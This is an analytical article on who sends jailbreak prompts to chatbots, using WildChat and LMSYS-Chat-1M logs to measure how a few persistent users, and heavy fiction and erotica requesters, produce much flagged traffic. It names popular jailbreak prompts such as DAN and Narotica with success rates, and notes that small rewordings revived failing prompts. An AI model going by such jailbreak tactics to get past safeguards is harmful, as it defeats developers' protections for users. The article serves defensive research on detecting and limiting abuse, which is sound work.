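# How a few persistent users account for much of the jailbreak traffic on AI chatbots

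## What is being counted: users, attempts and concentration

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI chatbot to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon or, on many services, explicit sexual writing. Some jailbreaks are a sentence long, while others are elaborate scripts that ask the model to play a character without rules, like DAN ("Do Anything Now").

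Much of the research on jailbreaks is about the prompts and which wordings work on which models. Who sends them also matters for defense. If thousands of people each try once out of curiosity, a company has little to go on except the prompt, so it needs a prompt-level defense, a safeguard that judges each prompt or reply by itself. If a few people come back day after day, the company can also use their history in an account-level defense, which judges or restricts an account based on its behavior over many prompts or conversations. Conversation logs can help show which situation a service is in, but it is easy to count the wrong thing in them.

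### Attempts, refusals and flags

A jailbreak attempt is a prompt meant to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, whether or not the prompt works. Logs don't record the user's purpose, so researchers have to infer it from the text. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "jailbreaking" for queries in which the user tries to trick the chatbot into toxic output with harmless-looking text. In one example, the user asks the model to become another AI called DUDE, which can do anything. In another prompt from the collection, the user politely asks for an IQ ranking of people by race, which is toxic but falls outside this definition because it involves no trick.

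A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the request. Models sometimes decline because they lack the ability, so a refusal does not show that the user wanted anything forbidden. Refusals are also hard to recognize, because a model can decline part of a request and help with the rest. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of whether users keep chatting after a refusal, had two AI judges label the same replies. The judges agreed on 89% of first replies overall, but in one sample of GPT-4o-mini traffic, the second judge labeled 82% of the first judge's refusals as compliance.

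After a refusal, some users retry by sending the request again, verbatim or reworded. Some escalate by adding pressure, such as a jailbreak persona, manipulation or threats. Kireyev labels retries and escalation separately. The distinction is useful because a person whose harmless question the model refused by mistake will also reword it.

A flagged conversation is one that an automatic classifier marks as toxic, sexual, violent or otherwise risky. Flags are a tempting substitute for attempts because classifiers can process millions of conversations cheaply and the public logs already include flags.

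### Two public logs

Companies that run chatbots know which account sent which prompt, but they seldom release that data. Outside researchers rely heavily on two collections, both from free websites whose visitors agreed to have their chats released.

WildChat comes from two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a service that hosts machine-learning demos. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the project's website, notes that visitors needed no account. The first full release holds 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet (IP) addresses, or about five per address. Each address appears only as a hash, a scrambled string that is always the same for a given address, so researchers can link conversations without seeing the address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) cautions that a hashed IP address is an imperfect stand-in for a person, and far less reliable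 than the logins and cookies a company can use.

Ai2 warns that the anonymity of a service with no login might encourage conversations that users would avoid on a platform with registration. It also warns that the service mostly attracted developers and others connected to IT. WildChat is therefore useful for finding jailbreak attempts but a poor basis for estimating how common they are among the general public.

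A later release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, contains 4,743,336 conversations and runs to the end of July 2025. It labels a conversation toxic if either of two classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool or Detoxify, flags any utterance in it, including the model's replies, so long conversations have more chances to be flagged than short ones. About a third of the conversations are labeled toxic. The filtered edition, described in *WildChat 4.8M bucket*, leaves out these 1,543,476 conversations, and with them much of the traffic relevant to jailbreaks. Researchers have to justify a request for the full version.

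The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains one million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 on the demo site of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. The researchers counted 210,479 IP addresses but left them out of the release. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, lists fields for each conversation's text, model, language and moderation results, but none that identifies the user, so nobody outside the group can tell whether ten attempts came from ten people or from one.

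Zheng and colleagues found clusters of prompts built on the same template, which may indicate heavy senders, and suspected that scripts had submitted them in batches. Matching text cannot replace a user identifier, though, since many people may paste the same prompt. The users were also unusual. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the chats as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models and tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts early.

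Both collections are old for this field. *sharetrawl*, a newer archive of publicly shared chats, puts the usual lag between live traffic and public datasets at 6 to 12 months. WildChat's lag had reached 16 months by December 2026.

### Why a flag is not an attempt

Many flagged conversations contain no jailbreak attempt. A novelist may ask for a murder scene, or a user may swear at the model. Of the 54,427 flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 33,968 were flagged for sexual content, but a request for erotica is a jailbreak attempt only if the model is trained to refuse it and the user is trying to get around that training.

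Zheng and colleagues use "attempt" for any conversation with a flagged user message, and "success" for one with a flagged model reply. The 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna saw 7,083 attempts and 6,721 successes, or 95%. Llama-2-13B-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, saw 831 attempts and 53 successes, or 6%. But Zheng and colleagues describe Vicuna as a model without safety-related training, and most of its successes were sexual. Much of the 95% presumably comes from requests for erotica that the model had not been trained to refuse.

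*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) defines jailbreaking by harmful output "regardless of user intent", reasonably, since intent is difficult to measure in real logs. In practice, Creo and colleagues sorted 2.2 million conversations by toxicity score. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's side was toxic, and as a successful one if the model's side was toxic too. If the user's side was not toxic, they counted the conversation as normal. A disguised prompt that scores as harmless therefore counts as normal even when the reply is toxic. They conclude that jailbreak attempts are hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, but with these labels the comparison is closer to one between toxic and non-toxic chat.

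Flags also miss real attempts. Lin and colleagues labeled toxicity and jailbreaking separately in 10,166 prompts from the Vicuna demo and found that 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaking attempts. OpenAI's moderation tool of the time caught 10.5% of the jailbreaking prompts, and Perspective, another widely used toxicity tool, caught 1.2%. A model that Lin and colleagues trained on their own examples caught 83.5%, so better detection was possible in 2023. But the flags in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from OpenAI's 2023 tool, which Zheng and colleagues warn probably overlooks a good deal of harmful content.

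Refused attempts are also hard to classify, because the prompt is hostile but the reply is harmless. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety classifiers to new policies, identifies this as a source of systematic disagreement when researchers combine ToxicChat's two labels into a single verdict of safe or unsafe. A study of users should judge an attempt by its prompt, because someone who makes 50 attempts and gets 50 refusals has produced no harmful text but is the kind of person an account-level defense should notice.

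### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a small share of users produces a large share of some traffic. Take an invented service with 1,000 users:

| Users | Attempts each | Attempts in total | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 77% |
| 90 | 2 | 180 | 23% |
| 900 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of attempts made by the top x% of users. Here the top 1%, ten people, make 77% of the attempts, although 100 people, or 10% of users, have tried jailbreaking.

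Readers need to know which users are counted to interpret the top 1%'s share of attempts. Among the 100 people who tried a jailbreak, the top 1% is one person, who made 60 attempts, or 8% of the total. The average number of attempts per user also depends on who is counted. It is 0.78 across all users and 7.8 across those who tried, while the median person who tried made two.

A Lorenz curve shows how attempts are distributed across all users. It ranks users from fewest attempts to most and plots, for each share of users counted from the bottom, the share of all attempts they made. If everyone made the same number of attempts, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In the example, it stays at zero for the first 90% of users, reaches 23% at the 99% mark and then rises steeply to 100%. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It is 0 when all users make the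 same number of attempts and close to 1 when one user in a large population makes every attempt. In the example, it is 0.97.

*Beyond Bot Labels* (2026) estimated how much each of 635,082 sessions in an online store's logs had degraded the site's cache, the stored copies that let pages load quickly. The top 1% of sessions accounted for 48.8% of the estimated harm and the top 10% for 81%, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91.

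When a behavior is rare, the Gini can be high even if nobody repeats it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users make exactly one attempt each. The Gini is 0.90 because 90% of users made no attempts. (If a share *p* of users make equal numbers of attempts and the rest make none, the Gini is 1 − *p*.) Excluding users who made no attempts lowers it to 0. In the original example, the same exclusion lowers the Gini from 0.97 to 0.67, and the remaining 0.67 reflects the ten people who kept going.

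Prevalence differs from concentration, and it can also be measured in two ways: per conversation, as the share of conversations that contain an attempt, or per user, as the share of users who have made at least one. If the 1,000 users hold 20,000 conversations and each attempt falls in its own conversation, prevalence is 3.9% per conversation and 10% per user. If ten people had made all 780 attempts, prevalence would still be 3.9% per conversation but only 1% per user. When each attempt falls in its own conversation, prevalence per conversation exceeds prevalence per user only if the average person who tries makes more attempts than the average user has conversations. A higher figure per conversation than per user is therefore a strong sign of persistence.

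OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, reports rates by user and by message for another rare problem. Around 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages, so the rate by user was about seven times the rate by message.

### Volume and rate

A user's number of attempts is the product of two quantities:

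attempts = prompts sent × share of prompts that are attempts

Two people in the invented top 1% could have reached their 60 attempts in different ways. One sent 6,000 prompts, of which 1% were attempts, while the other sent 75, of which 80% were. The first is a heavy user, someone who has far more conversations than most, whatever they are about. The second looks more like a persistent user, someone who keeps making the same kind of refused or flagged request. The same person can be both a heavy user and a persistent one.

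*Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows why it helps to publish both the number of harmful items from each account and their share of its output. It ranks accounts by their number of toxic, manipulative or malicious items, and the top ten produced 20.5% of the network's total. The ranking alone cannot show whether these accounts were just busy, but 63% to 65% of the items from each account ranked second to seventh were toxic, so volume cannot be the whole explanation.

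The same check works for a whole population. If the busiest 1% of users send 30% of all prompts, and everyone makes the same number of jailbreak attempts per prompt, that 1% will also make 30% of the attempts. The pattern is evidence of different rates among users only if attempts are more concentrated than prompts, and when counts are small, some of the excess will be due to chance.

A defense that acts on the raw count wrongly treats the two people with 60 attempts alike. Suspending the heavy user blocks 5,940 ordinary prompts along with the 60 attempts, and their history is little help in predicting what they will send next, so a prompt-level defense suits that case better. Suspending the other person blocks 15 ordinary prompts, and if they carry on as before, there is a four in five chance that their next prompt is an attempt.

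Classifier errors make raw counts even less reliable. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent prompts, a person who sends 6,000 of them and never attempts a jailbreak will collect about 60 flags. Rate alone overstates the importance of people who send few prompts, since a newcomer who pastes in one DAN script and leaves has a rate of 100%. An account-level rule should require both a fair number of attempts and a high rate before triggering any drastic action.

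## Seven widely copied jailbreak prompts and the people who used them

People who want to jailbreak a chatbot often copy a prompt from a forum or website instead of writing one. The text of a copied prompt barely changes from one user to the next, so researchers can search a log for it and list the addresses it came from.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports how often each of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts occurred, how many users sent it and how often it succeeded. The figures cover the dataset's first full release, which runs from April 2023 to the end of April 2024, and count each IP address as a user. The last column below, which is not in the paper, divides uses by IP addresses.

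| Prompt | Uses | Addresses | Success rate | Uses per address (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.82% | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.83% | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.34% | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.91% | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.78% | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.42% | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.16% | 6.1 |

Do Anything Now (DAN) came from two and a half times as many addresses as Narotica, but the average Narotica address sent its prompt about four times as often. The difference probably has to do with the prompts' purposes. DAN was famous, and many people may have tried it once out of curiosity. Narotica casts the model as a character without restrictions and asks it for an interactive erotic story, which a user may well want again. Each new conversation started with a blank history, so returning users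 had to paste the prompt again.

Users who send a jailbreak repeatedly may not have been refused repeatedly. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, linked near-identical story prompts in a later WildChat release into "edit trees", which show how users revised a prompt over time. In 83.1% of the trees that contained a jailbreak, the opening prompt was one, so most of these users started with the jailbreak instead of turning to it after a refusal. Some repeated uses are retries, though. Kireyev found a WildChat address that sent an identical DAN prompt twice and got one refusal and one answer.

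### How few users, and how persistent

At most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the 204,736 in the release, account for all 9,845 uses of the seven prompts. The true number may be lower because this total counts an address once for each of the prompts it used. It could be as low as 531, or 0.3%, if every address that used another of the prompts also used DAN.

If these users were persistent, the share of conversations containing the prompts should be higher than the share of users who sent them. If each use fell in its own conversation, the seven prompts appeared in 0.95% of conversations but came from at most 0.63% of addresses. An address that sent any of them would then have done so in at least 7.6 conversations on average, while the average WildChat address had about five conversations in total.

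Zhao and colleagues do not say whether an occurrence is a conversation or a single message, so someone who pasted Narotica five times in one conversation might be counted five times. The share of conversations is still higher than the share of addresses as long as the 9,845 uses were spread over at least 6,600 or so conversations. That seems likely for prompts that people mostly use to open a conversation, but it can't be confirmed from the published table.

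The table also leaves out how much else these addresses sent, so it cannot separate persistent users from heavy ones.

### What the averages hide

Narotica's average of 18.5 uses per address could mean that each of the 211 addresses sent the prompt 18 or 19 times, or that 210 sent it once and one sent it 3,693 times. In the second case, a company could have stopped 95% of the Narotica traffic by suspending one user.

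The truth is presumably somewhere in between, with a typical address well below the average. Deshmukh and colleagues found that edit trees were very unevenly distributed among people who revised story prompts. Their 2,583 inferred users averaged 9.4 edit trees, but the median user had one and the most active had 5,560.

If no address used more than one of the prompts, the table shows that the 299 addresses behind Narotica and EroticaChan made up 23% of the total and accounted for 49% of the uses. That 49% is a minimum for the busiest 23% of addresses, because uneven use within the seven groups could only raise their share. Zhao and colleagues did not publish counts for individual addresses, so we can't tell how much higher the share might be.

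Counting users by IP address is also imprecise. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, so one person can appear as several users. People on a shared network can also appear as one user. Matching text does not solve this for copied prompts. When Deshmukh and colleagues found near-identical story prompts under different addresses, they recognized that people might have shared the text, but thought it simpler to assume that one person was using several networks, and merged the addresses. That is sensible for a long story someone made up, but applying the same rule to DAN could count hundreds of strangers as one very persistent user.

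### Jailbreaks outside the seven

A count of seven well-known prompts misses jailbreaks that people wrote themselves or reworded heavily. The jailbreak tactics that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were so varied that even the most common ones made up only a small fraction of the total.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, searched a WildChat sample for jailbreaks without starting from a list of known prompts. They wanted harmless queries for testing a jailbreak detector, so they had to remove any jailbreaks first. They sent the sampled prompts to another model, Mistral, and read the 1,200 that drew a toxic reply. Only 54 of these were jailbreaks, about 0.3% of the sample. The search would have missed any jailbreak that failed on Mistral, so the true share is probably higher.

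WildChat's unusual user base may have raised the 0.6% figure. Zhao and colleagues report that people shared the link to the WildChat chatbot on several Reddit forums, and Reddit was also a major source of jailbreak prompts.

### Do people reuse the prompts that work?

If people come back because a prompt works, better safety training could reduce the number of attempts as well as their success rate. The table seems to lend this some support, since the two prompts with the lowest success rates, DAN and Alphabreak, also have the fewest uses per address.

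The evidence that more successful prompts had more uses per address is weak. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.43, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). With only seven prompts, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about a third of the time. Among the five prompts with success rates above 60%, the correlation is −0.6. JailMommy had the highest success rate but only 6.1 uses per address, while Narotica had a lower success rate and three times as many uses per address.

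The success rates are also hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues counted a use as successful if either Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply. These tools flagged 6.58% of all chatbot replies in WildChat, so DAN's 15.83% is more than twice the overall rate. But most flagged messages contain sexual content, and a prompt for erotica will trigger the classifiers whenever it works. A successful DAN prompt may produce a calm, polite answer to a forbidden question, which a toxicity classifier can easily miss.

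Piet and colleagues note that a reply can also look harmless when the jailbreak works because the classifier makes a mistake or the request is mild. In some cases there may be no request at all. Of the roughly 900 reusable jailbreaks they confirmed in a collection from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, fewer than one in ten came with a harmful question. Someone who pastes only the template may get only a greeting from the chatbot in character.

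A laboratory test can avoid this problem by adding a forbidden question to every prompt. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with 55 jailbreaks, including versions of DAN, and counted a success only if the model answered the question. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one. These results suggest that DAN's low success rate in WildChat may partly reflect what people asked and how Zhao and colleagues measured success, although the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

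The share of toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to a model update by OpenAI. A prompt that people used mostly before the update would therefore look more effective than an equally good prompt that spread later.

Even a strong correlation would not show that success causes reuse. People may want erotica more often than they want an uncensored opinion, which would raise both uses and flags for the erotic prompts. Failure can also add uses, because some people retry. And because the success rate is an average over uses, someone who sends a prompt 1,000 times affects the rate 1,000 times as much as someone who sends it once.

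WildChat's hashed IP addresses would allow a better test. Researchers could compare how often people came back when their first use of a prompt was refused with how often they came back when it was answered. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers an identical prompt, so chance would partly decide which group a person fell into, much as in a randomized experiment. Zhao and colleagues printed only the Narotica prompt in full, so researchers have to request the other six.

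### The people who supplied the prompts

Shen and colleagues also studied where such prompts came from. They collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on Discord (a chat service divided into separate servers), on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreak prompts, relying mainly on the platforms' own tags and sources dedicated to jailbreaks.

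Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 (79%) did so only once, and together they supplied 45% of the prompts in the collection. Another 28 accounts (3.5%) kept refining and sharing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. They shared about nine prompts each, or roughly 250 in total, which is about 18% of the collection.

The most prolific account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, about one a week. Its user discussed strategy with others and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. On another Discord server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected there.

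These authors had reason to persist because prompts stopped working. When Shen and colleagues tested the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. One person willing to make such changes could keep a prompt working for everyone who copied it.

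Shen and colleagues also sorted the prompts into 131 clusters of similar text, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared the prompts in each of these over 42 days. For the larger clusters, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days.

Two of the WildChat prompts appear in the larger clusters. The cluster that contains the original DAN includes versions shared by 39 accounts between January and October 2023, while 531 WildChat addresses used DAN. Another cluster, with "Alphabreak" as a keyword, came from 22 accounts, while 72 WildChat addresses used the prompt of that name. WildChat was only one website, so the people who used these prompts probably outnumbered those who shared them by much more than these figures show. The Alphabreak cluster took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently in part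 because people on Discord asked others not to post the prompts publicly, where companies might notice them.

Nobody has linked these accounts to WildChat addresses, so it is unknown whether the 28 long-term contributors were also heavy chatbot users. An account that shares a prompt may not have written it, and one person may hold several accounts. Platform tags are also a loose way to identify jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 distinct prompts from a larger release of the same collection and set aside 1,036 as explicit role-plays. Many of these could still be jailbreak attempts, but they were written for one scenario, and a user could not attach a different request to them.

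Copied prompts are easier to block, since a filter that recognizes Narotica can stop it from any address. The filter needs updates as authors revise their prompts, but Piet and colleagues found that reusable jailbreaks changed slowly during 2023. A detector trained on one month of data missed 4% of the jailbreaks in their test set over the following months. Retraining it weekly on its own labels cut that to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Account history is more useful when people write their own prompts or rework old ones until no filter recognizes them.

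Both counts describe the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, and copied prompts later became much less reliable. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tested jailbreaks from online communities on newer models, measured success rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, a site for sharing code. Visitors still far outnumber contributors on a subreddit for jailbreaking Claude, where one author's prompts are among the most discussed. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) reports 37,000 weekly visitors and 148 weekly contributions there.

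## Heavy users of AI-written fiction and erotica

People wrote several of the widely copied WildChat jailbreaks to get erotic stories. Many other visitors asked for stories without a jailbreak, and some came back for months.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) classified 34% of the English conversations in WildChat's first full release (195,271 of 573,453) as requests for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. About 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of these conversations. Most flagged English conversations in WildChat are fiction, so a few people asking for stories could account for much of the traffic that looks risky.

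### How a model labeled the conversations

Gupta and colleagues first excluded conversations with words that suggest another task, such as "python", "cover letter" or "literature review". They then used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to classify each remaining conversation from its first three exchanges. The model labeled whether the user wanted fiction, whether this was fan fiction (which borrows characters or settings from existing works), and whether the user was trying to get sexually explicit content.

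The explicit label is based on the request, so it applies even if the chatbot declined. It therefore tracks attempts more closely than WildChat's toxicity flags, which also cover the chatbot's replies. But it doesn't separate plain requests for erotica from those that use a jailbreak.

To check the model, the three researchers read 300 random conversations and agreed on their own labels. They judged that 97% of the conversations the model labeled as fiction were fiction, and the model identified 94% of the fiction in the sample. It was less accurate on explicit content. 84% of the conversations it labeled explicit were explicit, and it identified only 69% of the explicit ones. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, it contains about 70,000 explicit conversations, compared with the 57,724 that the model identified. The 69% is a rough estimate because a random sample of 300 would contain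 only about three dozen explicit conversations.

### From addresses to estimated users

Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid counting the same person more than once by merging addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts of more than 30 characters. This reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users.

They acknowledge that the rule can wrongly combine people who copied the same template. It also counts someone who connects from two states as two users.

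The 12,947 addresses must be those behind the fiction conversations alone, not all the English ones, although Gupta and colleagues label the figure as the total number of unique addresses. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, counted 98,334 addresses behind the English conversations in the same release. If only 12,947 addresses had produced all 573,453 conversations, each would have averaged 44, compared with about five for WildChat as a whole.

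Together, the two counts suggest that requests for fiction came from about 13% of English-language addresses but appeared in 34% of English conversations. As with the seven jailbreak prompts, this gap suggests that some people returned repeatedly.

### A few hundred people's tastes

About 200 users, or 2% of the 10,082, produced at least 156,000 fiction conversations. That is an average of more than 770 each, or about two a day over the 13 months of the release. The other 98% averaged fewer than four each.

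When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the English conversations fell from 34% to 7.1%. The 34% is useful to someone paying for the servers, but the 7.1% is a better measure of what people use chatbots for, because about 200 people account for most of the fiction. Without their stories, fiction would make up at most 9% of the remaining English conversations.

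The *Washington Post* had used a milder correction in its own WildChat analysis. It focused on the first prompt that each user sent each day, according to the German technology site Basic Thinking (2024). Willison (2024), a programmer whom the reporters interviewed, writes that 21% of a random sample of 458 were creative writing and role-play. A person who visited on 100 days could still count 100 times under this rule, so it makes sense that the figure falls between 34% and 7.1%. The comparison is loose because the categories differ and the newspaper started from a smaller set of conversations.

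Individual users can distort more specific findings even further. The most common fictional world in the stories was *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a 2017 horror video game. It accounted for 22,381 conversations, or 11.5% of the fiction, more than four times as many as the runner-up. When Gupta and colleagues counted one conversation per user, the game dropped far down the ranking, and *Game of Thrones* and *Pokémon* rose to the top group. The first ranking largely reflected one person's use, so it would be a poor guide for a company planning its products.

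*Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that WildChat is skewed toward power users compared with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, so it may be an extreme case. But the problem can affect any log in which some people chat far more than others, and it isn't limited to fiction. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trained models to imitate users, found a single prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations.

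Removing duplicates is a poor substitute for counting users, especially in a study of jailbreaks. It would reduce the DAN prompts sent from hundreds of addresses to a handful of examples, while someone who wrote 900 different stories would still count 900 times.

### The same story, thousands of times

Gupta and colleagues describe two kinds of heavy fiction user. "Infinite story demanders" request nearly the same story again and again, sometimes for months. "Story cyclers" work on one story for a while and then move to another.

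The most prolific user in the dataset was an infinite story demander who produced much of the *Doki Doki* traffic. Over several months, this person began thousands of conversations with almost the same scene, in which a character unexpectedly goes into labor. The prompt often stopped in the middle of a line of dialogue, and the chatbot wrote a slightly different ending each time.

One story cycler held more than 900 conversations over eleven months, most of them within a few weeks. More than 30 were versions of a time-travel story about a news editor who wants to undo her parents' forced marriage. The user added or changed small details, such as making a scarf magical, then switched to fake news articles and later returned to the editor's story.

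To measure repetition, Gupta and colleagues grouped similar opening prompts into clusters and calculated:

repetition rate = 1 − (number of clusters ÷ number of fiction conversations)

A user whose ten conversations fall into two clusters has a rate of 80%. The rate averaged 42% among the 4,413 estimated users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the busiest 2% of them, and 85% among the ten most prolific. Some of this increase comes from the formula, since a person who sends the same prompt twice has a rate of 50%, while one who sends it 100 times has a rate of 99%. Jailbreak templates may also inflate the rate, because two conversations that open with the Narotica template share several hundred words even if their stories differ.

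An innocent explanation for the repetition is that people enjoy it. Gupta and colleagues point to Reddit users who call AI story generators addictive, and to a study of audiobook listeners in which one person played the same trilogy for more than five hours a day. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret repeated edits as a way for users to explore a story's possibilities by adding, removing, changing or extending elements such as plot and characters.

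Alternatively, the users may have been dissatisfied and kept trying until they got a version they liked. The *Doki Doki* user often restarted from the same prompt several times, then extended it with part of one of the chatbot's replies. This user seems to have been picking a favorite reply and building on it. Gupta and colleagues favor enjoyment as the main explanation but say they can't be sure without talking to users.

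Under either explanation, a user could send nearly the same text dozens of times without being refused. The prompts alone would look much like those of someone retrying a refused request, so an analyst has to read the replies to tell the difference.

Repetition can also make a person look like a program. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study ordinary users, so they removed 5,777 addresses that they classified as scripted. One of their criteria was the same 120-character passage appearing in at least eight of an address's messages. The *Doki Doki* user would almost certainly meet that criterion, although the edits suggest that a person was reading the results. Zhang and colleagues later excluded people who mainly treated the chatbot as a jailbreak target. Both steps are reasonable for research on personal assistants, but a study of persistent users can't start from data cleaned this way.

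### How much of the flagged traffic is fiction

Gupta and colleagues counted how many of the conversations labeled toxic or sexually explicit were fiction. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| English conversations | Total | Fiction | Fiction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 573,453 | 195,271 | 34% |
| Labeled toxic | 94,870 | 67,744 | 71% |
| Labeled sexually explicit | 57,724 | 52,231 | 90% |

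WildChat's toxicity classifiers flagged 35% of the fiction conversations and 7% of the others. The model was used to find attempts to get erotic content, and most written erotica is fiction, which makes the 90% figure less surprising.

Even if a few people produce most of the fiction, and fiction makes up most of the flagged traffic, those people may not produce most of the flagged traffic, because the heaviest fiction users need not be the ones whose conversations were flagged. Someone who generated a thousand harmless time-travel stories would rank near the top for fiction but add little to the flags. The number of flagged conversations per user would settle the question, but Gupta and colleagues did not publish it.

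Their totals do give a minimum for how many flagged conversations came from the top 2% of fiction users. The less active 98% held at most 39,054 fiction conversations. Even if the classifiers had flagged every one, the top 2% must have produced the other 28,690 flagged fiction conversations. So about 200 estimated users, roughly 0.2% of the English-language total, produced at least 30% of all flagged English conversations.

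The real share is probably well above 30%, since the classifiers are very unlikely to have flagged every story by a light user. If they flagged the top 2% at the same rate as other fiction users, the top 2% would account for 57% of the flagged conversations. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published the flagging rates for the two groups.

Mistakes in merging addresses would not change the result much. If Gupta and colleagues merged addresses that belonged to different people, the top 2% contains more than 200 people. But merging removed only 2,865 addresses in total, so the group covers at most about 3,100 addresses, or 3% of those with English conversations.

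The top 2% produced at least 27% of all English conversations through their fiction alone, so their minimum share of the flags, 30%, could just reflect how much they chatted rather than a higher rate of flags per conversation.

### Why erotica says little about weapons or crime

Zhao and colleagues report that 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual. Across WildChat, the tool marked 5.93% of messages as sexual and 0.79% as violent, and violent messages can be fiction too.

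Requests for help with a crime may not appear in these figures. Zhao and colleagues report results for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence from OpenAI's tool, and for insults, obscenity, threats and similar categories from Detoxify. A politely worded question about how to make a weapon or launder money doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

The people who ask such questions may also behave differently from fiction readers, who may keep wanting new stories. Someone who has obtained working instructions has less reason to ask again. A person planning a crime might make a few careful attempts and leave, or might try for weeks, and we can't tell from the fiction data which is more common. Blocking WildChat's 200 heaviest fiction users would have removed at least 30% of the flagged English conversations, possibly without stopping anyone who wanted to build a weapon.

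## Repeat addresses in later WildChat data, and how far an address stands for a person

The counts of copied jailbreaks and fiction come from WildChat's first full release. Kireyev drew ten samples from the restricted version of the later release, which covers newer models and keeps the conversations labeled toxic. The study's appendices list how many addresses each sample came from and what share of its conversations came from addresses that appear more than once in that sample.

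Three of the samples are general traffic, and Kireyev selected the other seven for risky content. The last column is calculated. Each address that appears once accounts for one conversation, so the number of one-time conversations equals the number of one-time addresses, and the remaining addresses are repeaters.

| Model | Period | Conversations | Addresses | Conversations from repeat addresses | Repeat addresses, share of all (calculated) |
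|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General traffic** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | Aug–Oct 2024 | 14,848 | 9,260 | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | 15,320 | 6,813 | 59% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Apr–Jul 2025 | 12,061 | 2,231 | 83% | 8% |
| **Selected for risky content** | | | | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | Apr–Jun 2023 | 21,400 | 3,929 | 88% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Jun 2023–Feb 2024 | 29,936 | 10,130 | 76% | 29% |
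| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 version) | Nov 2023–Mar 2024 | 36,410 | 4,483 | 93% | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 version) | Jan–May 2024 | 24,769 | 3,676 | 92% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Aug–Nov 2024 | 14,966 | 10,399 | 34% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | 19,231 | 4,270 | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Apr–Jul 2025 | 20,690 | 1,017 | 96% | 19% |

Kireyev rounds the repeat shares to whole percentages, so the figures calculated from them could be off by three or four percentage points, or by ten for the risky GPT-4.1-mini sample.

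That sample is the most extreme. Its 1,017 addresses averaged about 20 conversations each, but most appeared only once. Even allowing for rounding, fewer than 300 addresses sent about 96% of the conversations.

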